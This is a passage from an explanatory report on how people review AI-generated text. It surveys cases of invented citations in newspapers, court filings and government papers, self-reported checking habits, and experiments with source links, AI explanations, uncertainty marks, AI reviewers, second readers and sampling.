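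Several people could have checked the list. Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer who produced it with AI, told 404 Media that he normally checked the AI's output but had not done so this time, and that he had no excuse for missing the errors. King Features, which distributes articles to newspapers, sold the supplement to the *Sun-Times* and several other papers. Willison (2025) quotes a follow-up report in which the owner of the *Sun-Times* said that nobody there had reviewed the supplement, and that it had never reviewed inserts from King Features. Buscaglia told NPR, in an article carried by The Public's Radio, that newspapers "trust that the content they purchase is accurate".

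This case is therefore weak evidence of how well people review, since apparently nobody checked the titles. A person who looked up two of the 15 titles at random would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one invented book.

Readers exposed the list within two days by posting photos of the page on social media. The attention then led to the discovery of other problems that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which had also run the supplement, reported that its article about hammocks cited journal references that seemed invented or that nobody could verify.

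### Court filings with invented cases

Opposing lawyers read briefs unusually critically because they benefit from finding mistakes. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark dispute in which the defendants' lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had run the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never looked up the cases himself.

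When the judge demanded an explanation, the lawyer filed a response with another false citation, then a draft reply that cited another nonexistent case. The judge decided the lawsuit against his client. In October 2026, she also ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

Opposing lawyers don't catch every error, however. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases and used a false quotation in an appeal. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that the opposing lawyers missed these errors and that the court mildly criticised them for it. The invented cases supported a legal standard that neither side disputed, so the opposing lawyers had little reason to look them up.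 Reviewers may likewise be least likely to check sources for statements they already believe.

Lack of time seems to have mattered in a Delaware case. In *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, Keckley (2026) reports that the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge fined the lawyer's two colleagues but not him, although he accepted responsibility for the AI citation errors.

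Even obvious errors can reach a court. In another New York case, a filing still contained the chatbot's introduction, "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* explains that the lawyer had let other people use his account to file papers he had neither written nor reviewed. A reader could hardly have missed the chatbot's introduction, so probably nobody had read the filing, even carelessly.

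Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of court cases involving AI-invented material. It had 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the list mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that the court did not discuss.

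Many of the people in these cases were not professionals. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict in which 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 UK cases by October 2026, including suspected ones.

*Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of new cases of false citations fell worldwide in the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have begun to check their citations more carefully, or AI tools may invent fewer citations. Judges may also have stopped writing about the problem because it had become routine, which would lower the count even if just as many false citations reached the courts.

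### Education Scotland's curriculum papers

A case made public in November 2026 involved a wider range of errors. Education Scotland, the national agency for school improvement, had published a series of papers to prepare for a reform of the school curriculum. Brodie Runciman, who trains teachers at the University of Edinburgh, found about 20 references to works that do not seem to exist. HeadTopics' *Education Scotland AI Fabricated Sources Curriculum Error* reports that one paper also said more than 200,000 pupils had studied physical education for the Higher, a school-leaving qualification. That summer, fewer than 150,000 pupils had taken exams in all subjects at the Higher and two other levels combined.

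Other papers placed the Last Supper on a Friday and garbled phrases in French and Spanish, according to HeadTopics' *Education Scotland AI Errors Spark Curriculum Reform Crisis*. An editor who knew French, or roughly how many pupils Scotland has, could have noticed some of these errors without looking anything up.

It is less certain that AI caused the errors. The agency says it used AI only to edit the papers and that the tool did not cause the inaccuracies, while Runciman suspects that AI wrote the original text. HeadTopics is also a weak source, because it summarises press reports and its account contains an obvious mistake. It calls a reference dated 2025 impossible because that year had not yet arrived, although Runciman raised his concerns in April 2026.

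Runciman first told the Scottish Government, which passed the matter back to Education Scotland. The agency corrected the papers and added a note about its use of AI, but the errors attracted wide attention only when newspapers reported them months later. Without that coverage, the case would probably have remained unknown, like any others that organisations have corrected quietly.

### Which errors become known

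None of these cases shows how good the reviewers were, because nobody reported how many errors the reviewers caught. Deloitte said only that its review had corrected some. If 20 errors escaped, the reviewers found 90% of the errors if they had corrected 180, but only 20% if they had corrected five. The cases also can't show that long texts get worse reviews, because a longer text usually contains more errors before review.

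Known cases also tend to involve texts with many errors. If an outsider has a 5% chance of noticing each invented source, a text with one invented source has a 5% chance of exposure, while a text with 14 has a 51% chance. Cronkite News (2025) describes an Arizona brief in which 12 of the 19 cited cases were invented, were misleading or did not support the argument. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that a journal retracted a study of China's space industry that had errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references. The table compares such texts with a hypothetical paper that has one invented reference.

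| Text | Sources or books listed | Faulty | Chance that five random checks include a faulty one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical paper | 40 | 1 | 13% |
| New York trademark brief | 60 | 14 | 75% |
| Korean study | about 40 | 17 | 95% |
| Arizona brief | 19 | 12 | over 99% |
| Chicago reading list | 15 | 10 | over 99% |

Looking up five sources usually isn't enough for the kind of paper that Zhao and colleagues found to be most common, though someone who knew only the famous cases might conclude that it is.

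The kind of error also affects whether people notice it. Anyone can check online whether a book exists, authors notice when someone credits them with a work they never wrote, and organisations recognise false claims about themselves. According to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026), the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI in June 2026 after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were untrue.

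A real source that does not support the statement it accompanies is much harder to find than an invented one, because someone has to read it. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than invented references. In LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors in court filings, however, 53% were invented cases and only 26% were misleading descriptions of real ones. The true proportions could be very different. If a set of texts contained 100 invented sources and 400 misused ones, and outsiders noticed 20% of the invented sources and 1% of the misused ones, they would report 20 invented sources and four misused ones, so the rarer error would make up five sixths of the known errors.

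Outsiders cannot check for some errors, so these could be common without ever causing a scandal. If a reply to a patient omits a warning, only the patient sees the reply, and she may not know that anything is missing. If a company report leaves out an important reservation from an internal study, nobody outside the company can compare the report with the study.

A text can also be unacceptable even if every fact in it is right. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays a *Guardian* report about a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in an assault case and asked it for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement possible, to obtain the highest sentence. The appeal judges said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Checking the statement against the transcript might have revealed nothing wrong, because the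 judges objected to how the officer had produced it.

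## What reviewers say they do

Published errors and records of review rarely show why someone checked one passage and skipped another, so researchers have tried to find out by asking people who use AI-generated text. Most say they check it, but survey results seem to differ on how often and how carefully.

### Health professionals at a Romanian hospital

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a hospital in Timișoara between January and March 2026. Of these, 56 used AI at least once a week for clinical documents, mainly referral letters and discharge summaries. On average, these 56 said they checked 70% of the AI-generated text they used "line by line against the source information" before entering it into a patient's record.

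This figure is the share of the text that reviewers say they check, so it doesn't show how many of them check everything or what they leave out. A doctor who answers 70% might check seven letters in ten from start to finish and the other three not at all. Another might check the doses and test results in every letter and skim the rest, which would probably catch more of the dangerous errors.

Of the 56 users, 36 (64%) had found an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment or safety. They said they checked 74% of the text on average, compared with 64% among those who had never found one. Finding an error may have made them more careful, or they may have found errors because they checked more. Some of the 20 who reported no such error may have missed one.

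Users who trusted AI more reported checking less, though the correlation was modest (−0.31, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Part of the correlation may come from the questionnaire, because two of the five statements in the trust score were about checking. One was that AI output needs checking word by word before any of it can be used. People who disagreed with that counted as more trusting, and they would probably check less.

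### Why the surveys seem to disagree

The best-known figure on checking comes from University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), including more than 32,000 employees (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). It found that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy (The New Times, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*), a result that newspapers and researchers often repeat.

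The study's country summaries label the item "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy". Taken literally, this includes an employee who did so once, perhaps with a suggested meeting title, so the 66% figure doesn't mean that two thirds of employees usually skip checking. If the figure covers only the 58% of employees who intentionally use AI at work, it amounts to about 38% of all employees.

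Peer reviewers for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave answers that sound far more reassuring. In July 2026, Kim, Deng and colleagues surveyed them for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), asking those who had used a language model, "How carefully did you read and verify the LLM outputs?" Of the 656 who answered, 84% chose "very carefully" or "extremely carefully" from five options.

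A smaller survey suggests that much of the contrast comes from the wording. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed ChatGPT users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and found that 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively and 11% never. The same answers could be reported as 89% of users checking the output or as 62% sometimes not checking it. The second figure is close to the 66% in the global survey.

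| Who answered | When | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees in 47 countries | From November 2024 | Having relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy | 66% |
| ChatGPT users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland | December 2024 to January 2025 | Whether they verify the output | 38% always, 51% selectively, 11% never |
| Health professionals in Timișoara | January to March 2026 | Share of AI-generated text they check line by line | 70% on average |
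| ICML peer reviewers | July 2026 | How carefully they read and verified the output | 84% very or extremely carefully |

Respondents may also mean different things when they say they check AI output. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), some described searching Google for reputable sources, and others described opening the links the AI provided. One wanted to know "how they want us to double check". A person who glances at the first search result and one who reads the cited article could both say they check AI output.

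Reliance on unevaluated output also varies by country. In China, 78% of employees had relied on it (University of Melbourne and KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI China snapshot*, 2025), compared with 51% in New Zealand (University of Melbourne and KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot*, 2025). Employees in China were also more likely to say they had made mistakes at work because of AI (73%, compared with 46%). This is consistent with the idea that less checking leads to more mistakes, but people who use AI more have more opportunities both to skip checks and to make mistakes.

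ICML's peer reviewers most often used AI to polish text they had written themselves. A writer knows what her own paragraph is supposed to say, so she can check the polished version much more easily than a doctor can check a discharge summary that an AI system drafted.

Respondents to the ICML survey were probably more careful than the average reviewer. Only about 7% of the conference's peer reviewers took part, and 41% of those who answered a question about awards had won the top award, compared with 25% of all peer reviewers. Winners of this award were more likely to say they had checked "extremely carefully". The organisers also excluded anyone they had caught using a language model against the rules.

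Finally, people like to appear careful. ICML had told its peer reviewers that they were fully responsible for their reviews and could face disciplinary action for invented content. The survey's anonymity should have made it easier to admit carelessness, but it would not correct the answers of people who may sincerely believe they are more careful than they are.

### Reasons for checking less

In their 12 interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues also asked about times when people had accepted AI output without examining it closely. The interviewees said how closely they looked depended on the stakes, the time available, their confidence in the system and their interest in the task. One said of working in a hurry, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality".

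The rational worker in Lijo's model would also check less when the stakes are low or errors seem rare, and a deadline can force her to stop early. Lack of interest is not a good reason to check less, because a dull letter can do as much harm as an interesting one. The stakes can also look different to the writer and the reader. A referral letter may be the doctor's tenth that day, but it may decide what treatment the patient gets.

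Checking also uses up some of the time AI is supposed to save. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Users in Timișoara estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day on documentation. If careful checking took most of that time, they would have little reason to use AI.

### Deliberate selection and unnoticed lapses

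Checking selectively can be sensible when there isn't time to check everything, and many people say they choose what to check by how much it matters. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 52% of respondents said they checked that AI-generated information was accurate before passing it on, and 39% said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to check. Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that experienced users may check the passages they consider error-prone and skim the rest, but their survey can't distinguish this from complacency.

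Selective checking works only if people can tell which text needs it. They often know in advance where an error would matter most, such as in a drug dose, but it is much harder to tell where the errors are. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues checked answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". That would usually miss errors that people can find only by comparing the answer with a source. It therefore seems easier to defend checking text because an error would matter than because the text looks wrong.

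Confidence based on experience has a similar weakness, because errors that a reviewer misses look to her like correct text. If she notices only a third of the errors, she will think the drafts are wrong a third as often as they are. In Lijo's model, this kind of excessive trust makes the worker check too little. As the reviewer checks less, she notices even fewer errors, so the drafts seem even better.

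Other people check less without choosing to and realise it only later. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Others noticed only when something went visibly wrong. Interviewees could also stay active without evaluating anything, by approving the AI's actions or repeatedly telling it to fix a problem. Like silent approvals, this activity shows that a person took part but not that she examined the work.

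Another interviewee was aware of doing this and called it "more of a discipline problem". A reminder might help someone who hasn't noticed a lapse but do little for someone who has decided the task isn't worth the effort.

The interviews can't show which is more common, because the interviewers asked specifically about lapses and people can describe only the ones they eventually noticed. The group also had only 12 people, with an average age of 28, and eight were students. Professional reviewers may behave differently, especially if they sign the text.

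### Comparing the answers with other evidence

Ryser and colleagues found that some participants who said they always verified AI output also admitted relying uncritically on its summaries. They may not have thought of a summary as something to verify. The 38% figure for people who "always" check is therefore probably too high.

The ICML study allows a rarer comparison between what reviewers reported and what they submitted. Of the peer reviewers who said they had worked under a complete ban on language models, 22.5% admitted using one. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that tries to recognise AI-generated text. It classified about 48% of reviews written under the ban as AI-generated or mixed. The figures may differ because some reviewers concealed their use even in an anonymous survey. But reviewers who answered the survey may also have followed the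 rules more often than those who didn't answer, and Pangram makes mistakes.

People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Among ICML's peer reviewers who used language models, 76% said their reviews had improved. The conference had randomly assigned some peer reviewers to the ban or a policy that allowed limited use. In comparisons of reviews of the same papers, senior reviewers' ratings showed no difference in quality between the two groups. The users could still be right, because many people ignored the ban. Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written in the group with the ban and 35% in the other, a difference too small for a modest benefit to show up clearly.

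None of this measures what share of errors people catch. That depends on how many of the errors are in the text a reviewer checks and how many of those she finds. Suppose errors are spread evenly and a doctor in Timișoara checks 70% of the text. If she finds a third of the errors in that portion, roughly the rate in Biro's experiment, she catches 23% of all errors. If she finds 80% of them, she catches 56%. She would give the same survey answer in both cases.

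Reviewers can't reliably judge how much they miss. Most of the physicians in Biro's study considered the drafts safe, although nearly all had left an error in. Research on peer review also gives little reason to rely on self-assessment. Kim and colleagues cite a study that found no correlation between peer reviewers' confidence and the quality of their reviews, and an experiment in which only one of 79 reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper.

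People who truthfully say they check AI output may still not be good at checking it. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of students endorsed verifying AI output, but students reported less improvement in judging its accuracy. One student who had found invented references now asks for a link and checks that the paper exists, but that doesn't test whether the paper supports the claim.

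Self-reports are more useful for learning about reasons and workload. An approval log can't show that a reviewer skipped a source because she had ten minutes left, but she may remember it. Several groups independently mention time pressure. Peer reviewers at ICML who acknowledged inappropriate or doubtful use of language models often blamed their workload, and some said they had relied on AI "more heavily" than they intended. Being too busy is also a convenient excuse for breaking a rule, so it helps to compare such answers with records. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and the average peer reviewer in the main part of the 2026 conference wrote about five reviews. The conference had far more to review, but these figures don't show whether each reviewer had more than before.

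None of these surveys reports whether people check long documents less thoroughly than short ones. Stoiacovici and colleagues asked users how long they spent on documentation each day and how much AI-generated text they checked, but they don't report whether those with more paperwork checked less. The complaints about time pressure support the idea that people spend less time on each page when they have more to read. They provide almost no evidence on whether people who keep the same pace also find fewer errors as they read more, because a reviewer whose attention fades on page 30 may feel just as careful as she did on page 1.

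## Trials of changes to the way text is reviewed

Reviewers often say they skip checks because they lack time, so one remedy is to make each check quicker, for example by showing the source beside the text. Organisations can also add a second reader, use an AI reviewer, or limit how much text one person handles. Researchers have tested display changes on machine-written text, though mostly on single sentences and short answers. The evidence for the other remedies is more indirect.

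### Putting the source beside the text

*Traceable Text* (2024) describes software that links each passage of an AI-generated summary to its source. In a usability study with patients' medical records, readers with these links answered questions about the source faster, and they were correct markedly more often where the summary contained a hallucination. In the pilot study *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians using source-linked summaries of heart failure patients' records often finished their tasks faster and were no less accurate. Participants in both studies were trying to learn about a patient, whereas someone who reviews a summary before release has to look for errors throughout.

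*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on the sources an AI system provided. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people judged whether to use an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. The two documents behind each verdict were in the same window, and participants only had to click on a box to read them. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

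The convenience of the display may explain only part of the difference. Participants had up to five minutes per claim and little else to do, but a doctor answering messages might ignore the boxes too. The experiment also can't show how many more wrong verdicts people rejected because they had the documents, since everyone had access to them.

A source link doesn't tell the reviewer which sentences to check. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) makes this point about ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM, where users still have to decide whether a cited passage supports the statement. Links help even less with omissions, because if the text leaves out a warning, there is no sentence to attach a link to.

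### Explanations that replace the source

An AI system can also read the source for the reviewer and explain whether the text is right. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared this with showing people the source. They asked 162 people to check AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had only an AI-generated explanation.

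The table gives the average time per correct judgement. The other columns follow from each group's average accuracy and the share of answers it accepted, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| What participants could see | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
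| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% |

People given an AI explanation worked fastest but missed more than half of the errors. Their overall accuracy was 81%, compared with 86% for people given the full article, a difference that was not statistically significant. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy could adopt the explanations to save time without noticing how many more errors people missed.

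The three groups were about equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones, with a d′, calculated from the rates in the table, of about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the paragraphs and 1.8 for the explanations. The main difference was that people given explanations were much more willing to accept an answer. They may have just followed the explanations. Irons and colleagues had asked the model to justify each answer, but for some wrong answers it explained why the answer was wrong. If it did so for about 40% of the wrong answers, people who always followed the explanations would have caught about 40% of the errors.

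This was a hard test for AI explanations, because participants read that a different AI would check the answer, but the researchers had told that AI to defend it. A model told to look for faults might have helped more. The participants were also members of the public and could not compare the explanation with the article.

The three paragraphs seem a better compromise, since they saved time without a significant loss of accuracy. They may work less well for answers that summarise or combine several parts of an article, where accuracy was somewhat lower than with the full article, though the difference could be due to chance.

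People's ratings of these aids are a poor guide to how well they work. Participants rated the AI explanations 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.3 for the paragraphs and 4.1 for the full article. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that eight people gave its source passages an average of 4.75 out of 5, but that rating doesn't show that the passages helped anyone catch an error.

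### Evidence with and without a verdict

Reviewers can also receive an explanation and the evidence together. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 83% of participants without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Participants with an explanation still did not accept significantly more of the AI's wrong verdicts. They accepted 32% or 39%, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 36% for participants without one. All three groups saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding an explanation to it.

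In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) also varied the verdict. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, asked people to judge the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. One group worked without help, while nine others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning or verdict. The main results come from the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least certain.

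Only the search results and quotations, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy. People who saw them judged 73.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 69.3% for people without help. They did better than people without help when the AI's hidden verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, judging 86% of those sentences correctly. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, which cancelled most of the benefit.

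These results suggest that it is safer to let AI find evidence than to let it state a conclusion. But the gain of four percentage points did not last. In a later round, when participants from the same pool had more practice at checking facts, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. The version with everything, including the AI's confidence in its verdict, now made them less accurate. A tool that helps new staff in a test may therefore stop helping, or even do harm, once they have learned the job.

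### Marking doubtful passages

Another way to direct a reviewer's attention is to mark the parts of a text that the model was unsure of. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three such displays with 192 people. Each person read eight answers to difficult medical questions, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web before deciding.

One display shaded words in red, using a darker shade for words to which the model had given a lower probability. These probabilities are an imperfect guide to truth. A good word may be shaded because the model divided the probability between it and an equally good alternative. The model may also give a false word a high probability, which leaves it unshaded.

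People agreed with 73.0% of the answers when they had the shading and 67.4% when they had no marks. They accepted more of the right answers, but also more of the wrong ones, an estimated 57% instead of 52%. Their accuracy hardly changed (64.8% with the shading and 65.7% without), so, as with the AI explanations, they accepted more answers without getting better at telling which were right. Some said the marks showed them where to look, while others called them "visual noise".

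Another display was a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. People who saw this diagram clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without marks, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One participant saw no need to verify anything because the AI had summarised all the key information.

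The drop in outside checking did not make people less accurate. They still got 64.6% of the questions right, probably because people without medical training had trouble judging the answers even after looking things up. One participant who reported checking carefully got half the questions wrong. The same display could do more harm where a quick lookup would settle the question, such as whether a cited article exists.

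The simplest display, a single score for the whole answer, made people less confident in their own judgements but did not significantly change their accuracy or how much they checked. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used typical estimates of uncertainty, which tend to be overconfident, so better estimates might produce better results.

### AI reviewers as a first pass

An AI reviewer can read the whole text first and give the human reviewer a list of possible errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test how many of them such a list would include. Some were false statements, and others were gaps left by deleting an important sentence. He then ran the papers through Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models and two commercial review services.

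The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Rerunning the same model found no new errors, so the gain came from combining different systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

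Human peer reviewers found about 30% of the major errors in the BMJ papers. The AI reviewers were tested on different papers with different errors, so the results don't show that they are better than people. People wrote both sets of papers, so neither result directly measures how well reviewers find errors in machine-written prose. Another AI system decided which of the AI reviewers' comments matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions. He ran the tests between March and June 2026, and newer models may do better.

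GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, less than the value of the time people need to read its comments. It made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, of which roughly seven would have matched a planted error. The others may have been real flaws in the original papers or false alarms, and Litvak did not determine which. At a minute per comment, a reviewer would need about 51 minutes per paper. All the systems in his comparison made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. At the same rate, reading them all to look for the 22 errors GPT-5.5 missed would take about six hours per paper.

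*Auditing AI peer reviewers* measured false alarms by running AI reviewers on unaltered copies of papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The false alarm rate was below 10% for most systems. The researchers counted only clear objections, so a human reviewer would also have to deal with vaguer remarks. Detection of the 357 planted errors depended heavily on the model. With the same instructions, the detection rates of three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points.

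In the astrophysics papers, a system that downloaded and read the cited works caught 46.7% of the misrepresented sources, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. The researchers had built the better system themselves, but its advantage makes sense, since an AI reviewer without access to the source has to rely on its training. On machine learning papers, where the models' training probably covered the literature better, several systems that didn't read the cited works did equally well.

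### Giving the reviewer the instructions behind the text

AI reviewers also catch far more omissions if they know what the text was supposed to contain. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted errors in 47 design documents, which describe how a program should work. An AI reviewer read each document with or without a scripted conversation in which a developer had agreed on the design with an AI system. From one document, Farrag removed a decision to stop the program from writing to disk during tests.

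The AI reviewer caught 62.4% of the missing decisions when it read only the document and 94.8% when it also had the conversation. Adding the conversation barely changed how many errors it caught that could be found from the document alone (88.4% without the conversation and 87.5% with it). In a smaller test with conversations of about 10,000 words, it still caught 92% of the missing decisions.

A clinic could do the equivalent by giving the reviewer the patient's message and a list of points the reply must cover. This would probably help human reviewers too, but Farrag tested only AI reviewers, and his scripts stated each decision clearly. In real conversations, people change their minds and leave things implicit. Someone also has to write the list, and reviewers will still miss a warning that is absent from both the list and the draft.

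### Does a first pass make people check less?

An AI reviewer's list could make people search less. AI prompts had this effect in the small breast-screening study, where detection of cancers the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%. The effect on text could be smaller or larger, but these figures allow a rough calculation.

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of errors. If the AI's list lowered that rate by the same proportion as in the breast-screening study, she would catch 33% of the errors that the AI missed. The table shows the share of all errors that the two would catch together, using the detection rates of the best and worst systems in Litvak's test. It assumes that she accepts every correct comment and that the errors the AI misses are no harder for her to catch than others.

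| AI reviewer catches | She searches as before | She searches less | She checks only the AI's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 88% | 81% | 71% |
| 30% | 72% | 53% | 30% |

A human reviewer working with a good AI reviewer finds more errors than she would alone, even if she searches less, but with a poor one she may find fewer. Under these assumptions, the AI reviewer has to catch at least 40% of the errors to make up for her reduced search. If she checks only the AI reviewer's list, she will miss the omissions and misused sources that AI reviewers tend to overlook.

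One way to avoid this is for the reviewer to mark the text before she sees the AI's list. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. But the reviewer still has to read everything, so the AI reviewer saves her no time.

An organisation could save time by asking people to check only the passages about which the AI is uncertain. Jain and colleagues calculated the effect of doing this for their 1,918 sentences. The AI fact-checker's verdicts alone were right 87.7% of the time. Replacing its verdicts on the 280 sentences it was least certain about (15% of the total) with the majority view of people who had seen the quotations raised accuracy to 91.3%.

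However, the fact-checker was also wrong about roughly 125 of the sentences it would have handled alone, about three quarters of the wrong verdicts left in the combined system. Even if people checked the uncertain sentences more carefully, these errors would remain, because people would never see them.

### A second human reader

If two people each catch 60% of the errors and work independently, they both miss 40% of 40%, or 16%, and so catch 84% together. But there may be some errors that neither can catch, perhaps because neither knows the subject or has the source. Suppose this is true of 30% of the errors. Each reader then catches about six in seven of the remaining 70%, and together they catch about 69% of all the errors. The second reader doubles the hours the organisation pays for but adds nine percentage points instead of 24. A third reader would add only about one more.

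Experiments suggest that people often misjudge the same sentences. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence from people working without help. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time. If five people with the same individual accuracy made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time, so many participants must have been wrong about the same sentences.

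Farrag found a similar pattern when the same AI reviewer read each document three times without the conversation. It missed 43 of the 141 omissions all three times. If every omission had been equally hard to find and the attempts had been independent, that number would have been only seven or eight. The 43 are 30% of the omissions, which happens to match the assumption in the calculation above. This shows that a blind spot of that size is realistic, though it gives no reason to expect the same figure for people.

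Under the search formula, even two fully independent readers catch no more errors than one who takes twice as long. A reader who catches 60% of the errors in ten minutes would catch 84% in twenty. The case for a second reader therefore depends on her bringing something different, such as knowledge of another field or a fresh memory. Litvak's results are consistent with this, since a different AI system found new errors and a second run of the same one did not.

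Organisations can create such differences by giving the readers different tasks. One reader could check every figure against its source while the other looks for missing warnings. Farrag cites a controlled experiment from 1995 in which Porter and colleagues had people inspect software requirements. Those who read with a particular scenario in mind found more faults than those who used a checklist or no set method. The requirements were prose, but they were written by people rather than AI.

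Adding a second reader also increases false alarms. If two readers each wrongly flag 4% of sound drafts independently, together they flag nearly 8%. Requiring them to agree on each flag would reduce false alarms, but it could also discard real errors that only one of them noticed. Porter and colleagues found that meetings to collect inspectors' findings could lose some findings this way.

### Checking a sample

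An organisation that can't review every text can review a random sample thoroughly. If 1% of all texts are faulty, the chance that 299 random ones are all sound is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. So if a reviewer finds no faults in 299 random texts, the organisation can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all texts are faulty.

This assumes that the reviewer would notice every faulty text. If she notices only 60% of them, she has to find nothing wrong in about 500 texts to support the same claim. If she notices a third, as the physicians did with the drafted replies to patients, she needs about 900. At that rate, a clean sample of 300 would show only that fewer than about 3% of the texts are faulty. A sample is therefore most useful if the reviewer has the sources at hand and much more time per text than in ordinary review.

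A good model will often fail this test. If 0.5% of texts are faulty, a sample of 300 has only a 22% chance of containing no faulty ones. It may be more useful to estimate the error rate than to try to prove it is below 1%. If a careful reviewer finds 15 faulty texts among 300, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 8%. Reviewers who know this figure are also less likely to trust the drafts too much.

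Sampling can tell a clinic whether to keep using a model, but it does little for the person who receives a faulty letter. If 50 of 10,000 letters are faulty, a sample of 300 will contain one or two of them on average, and the other 48 or so will go out. High-stakes letters need individual review even if the sample looks good.

### Changing the workload

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI systems gradually erodes the skills that supervision requires. They say people stop paying close attention when they have to approve one action after another, and forget how to do the work when they no longer do it themselves. They recommend that software slow people down at important decisions, and that employers rotate staff, teach them to recognise fatigue and give them ways to keep up their skills. This is a position paper about AI agents,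 systems that carry out tasks in many steps, and it does not test these measures on people who review text.

Jain and colleagues' results give some support to the advice about skills. Participants' accuracy without AI help on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in an early round to 82.7% in a later one, after they had gained practice. Some of the increase may have come from less able participants leaving.

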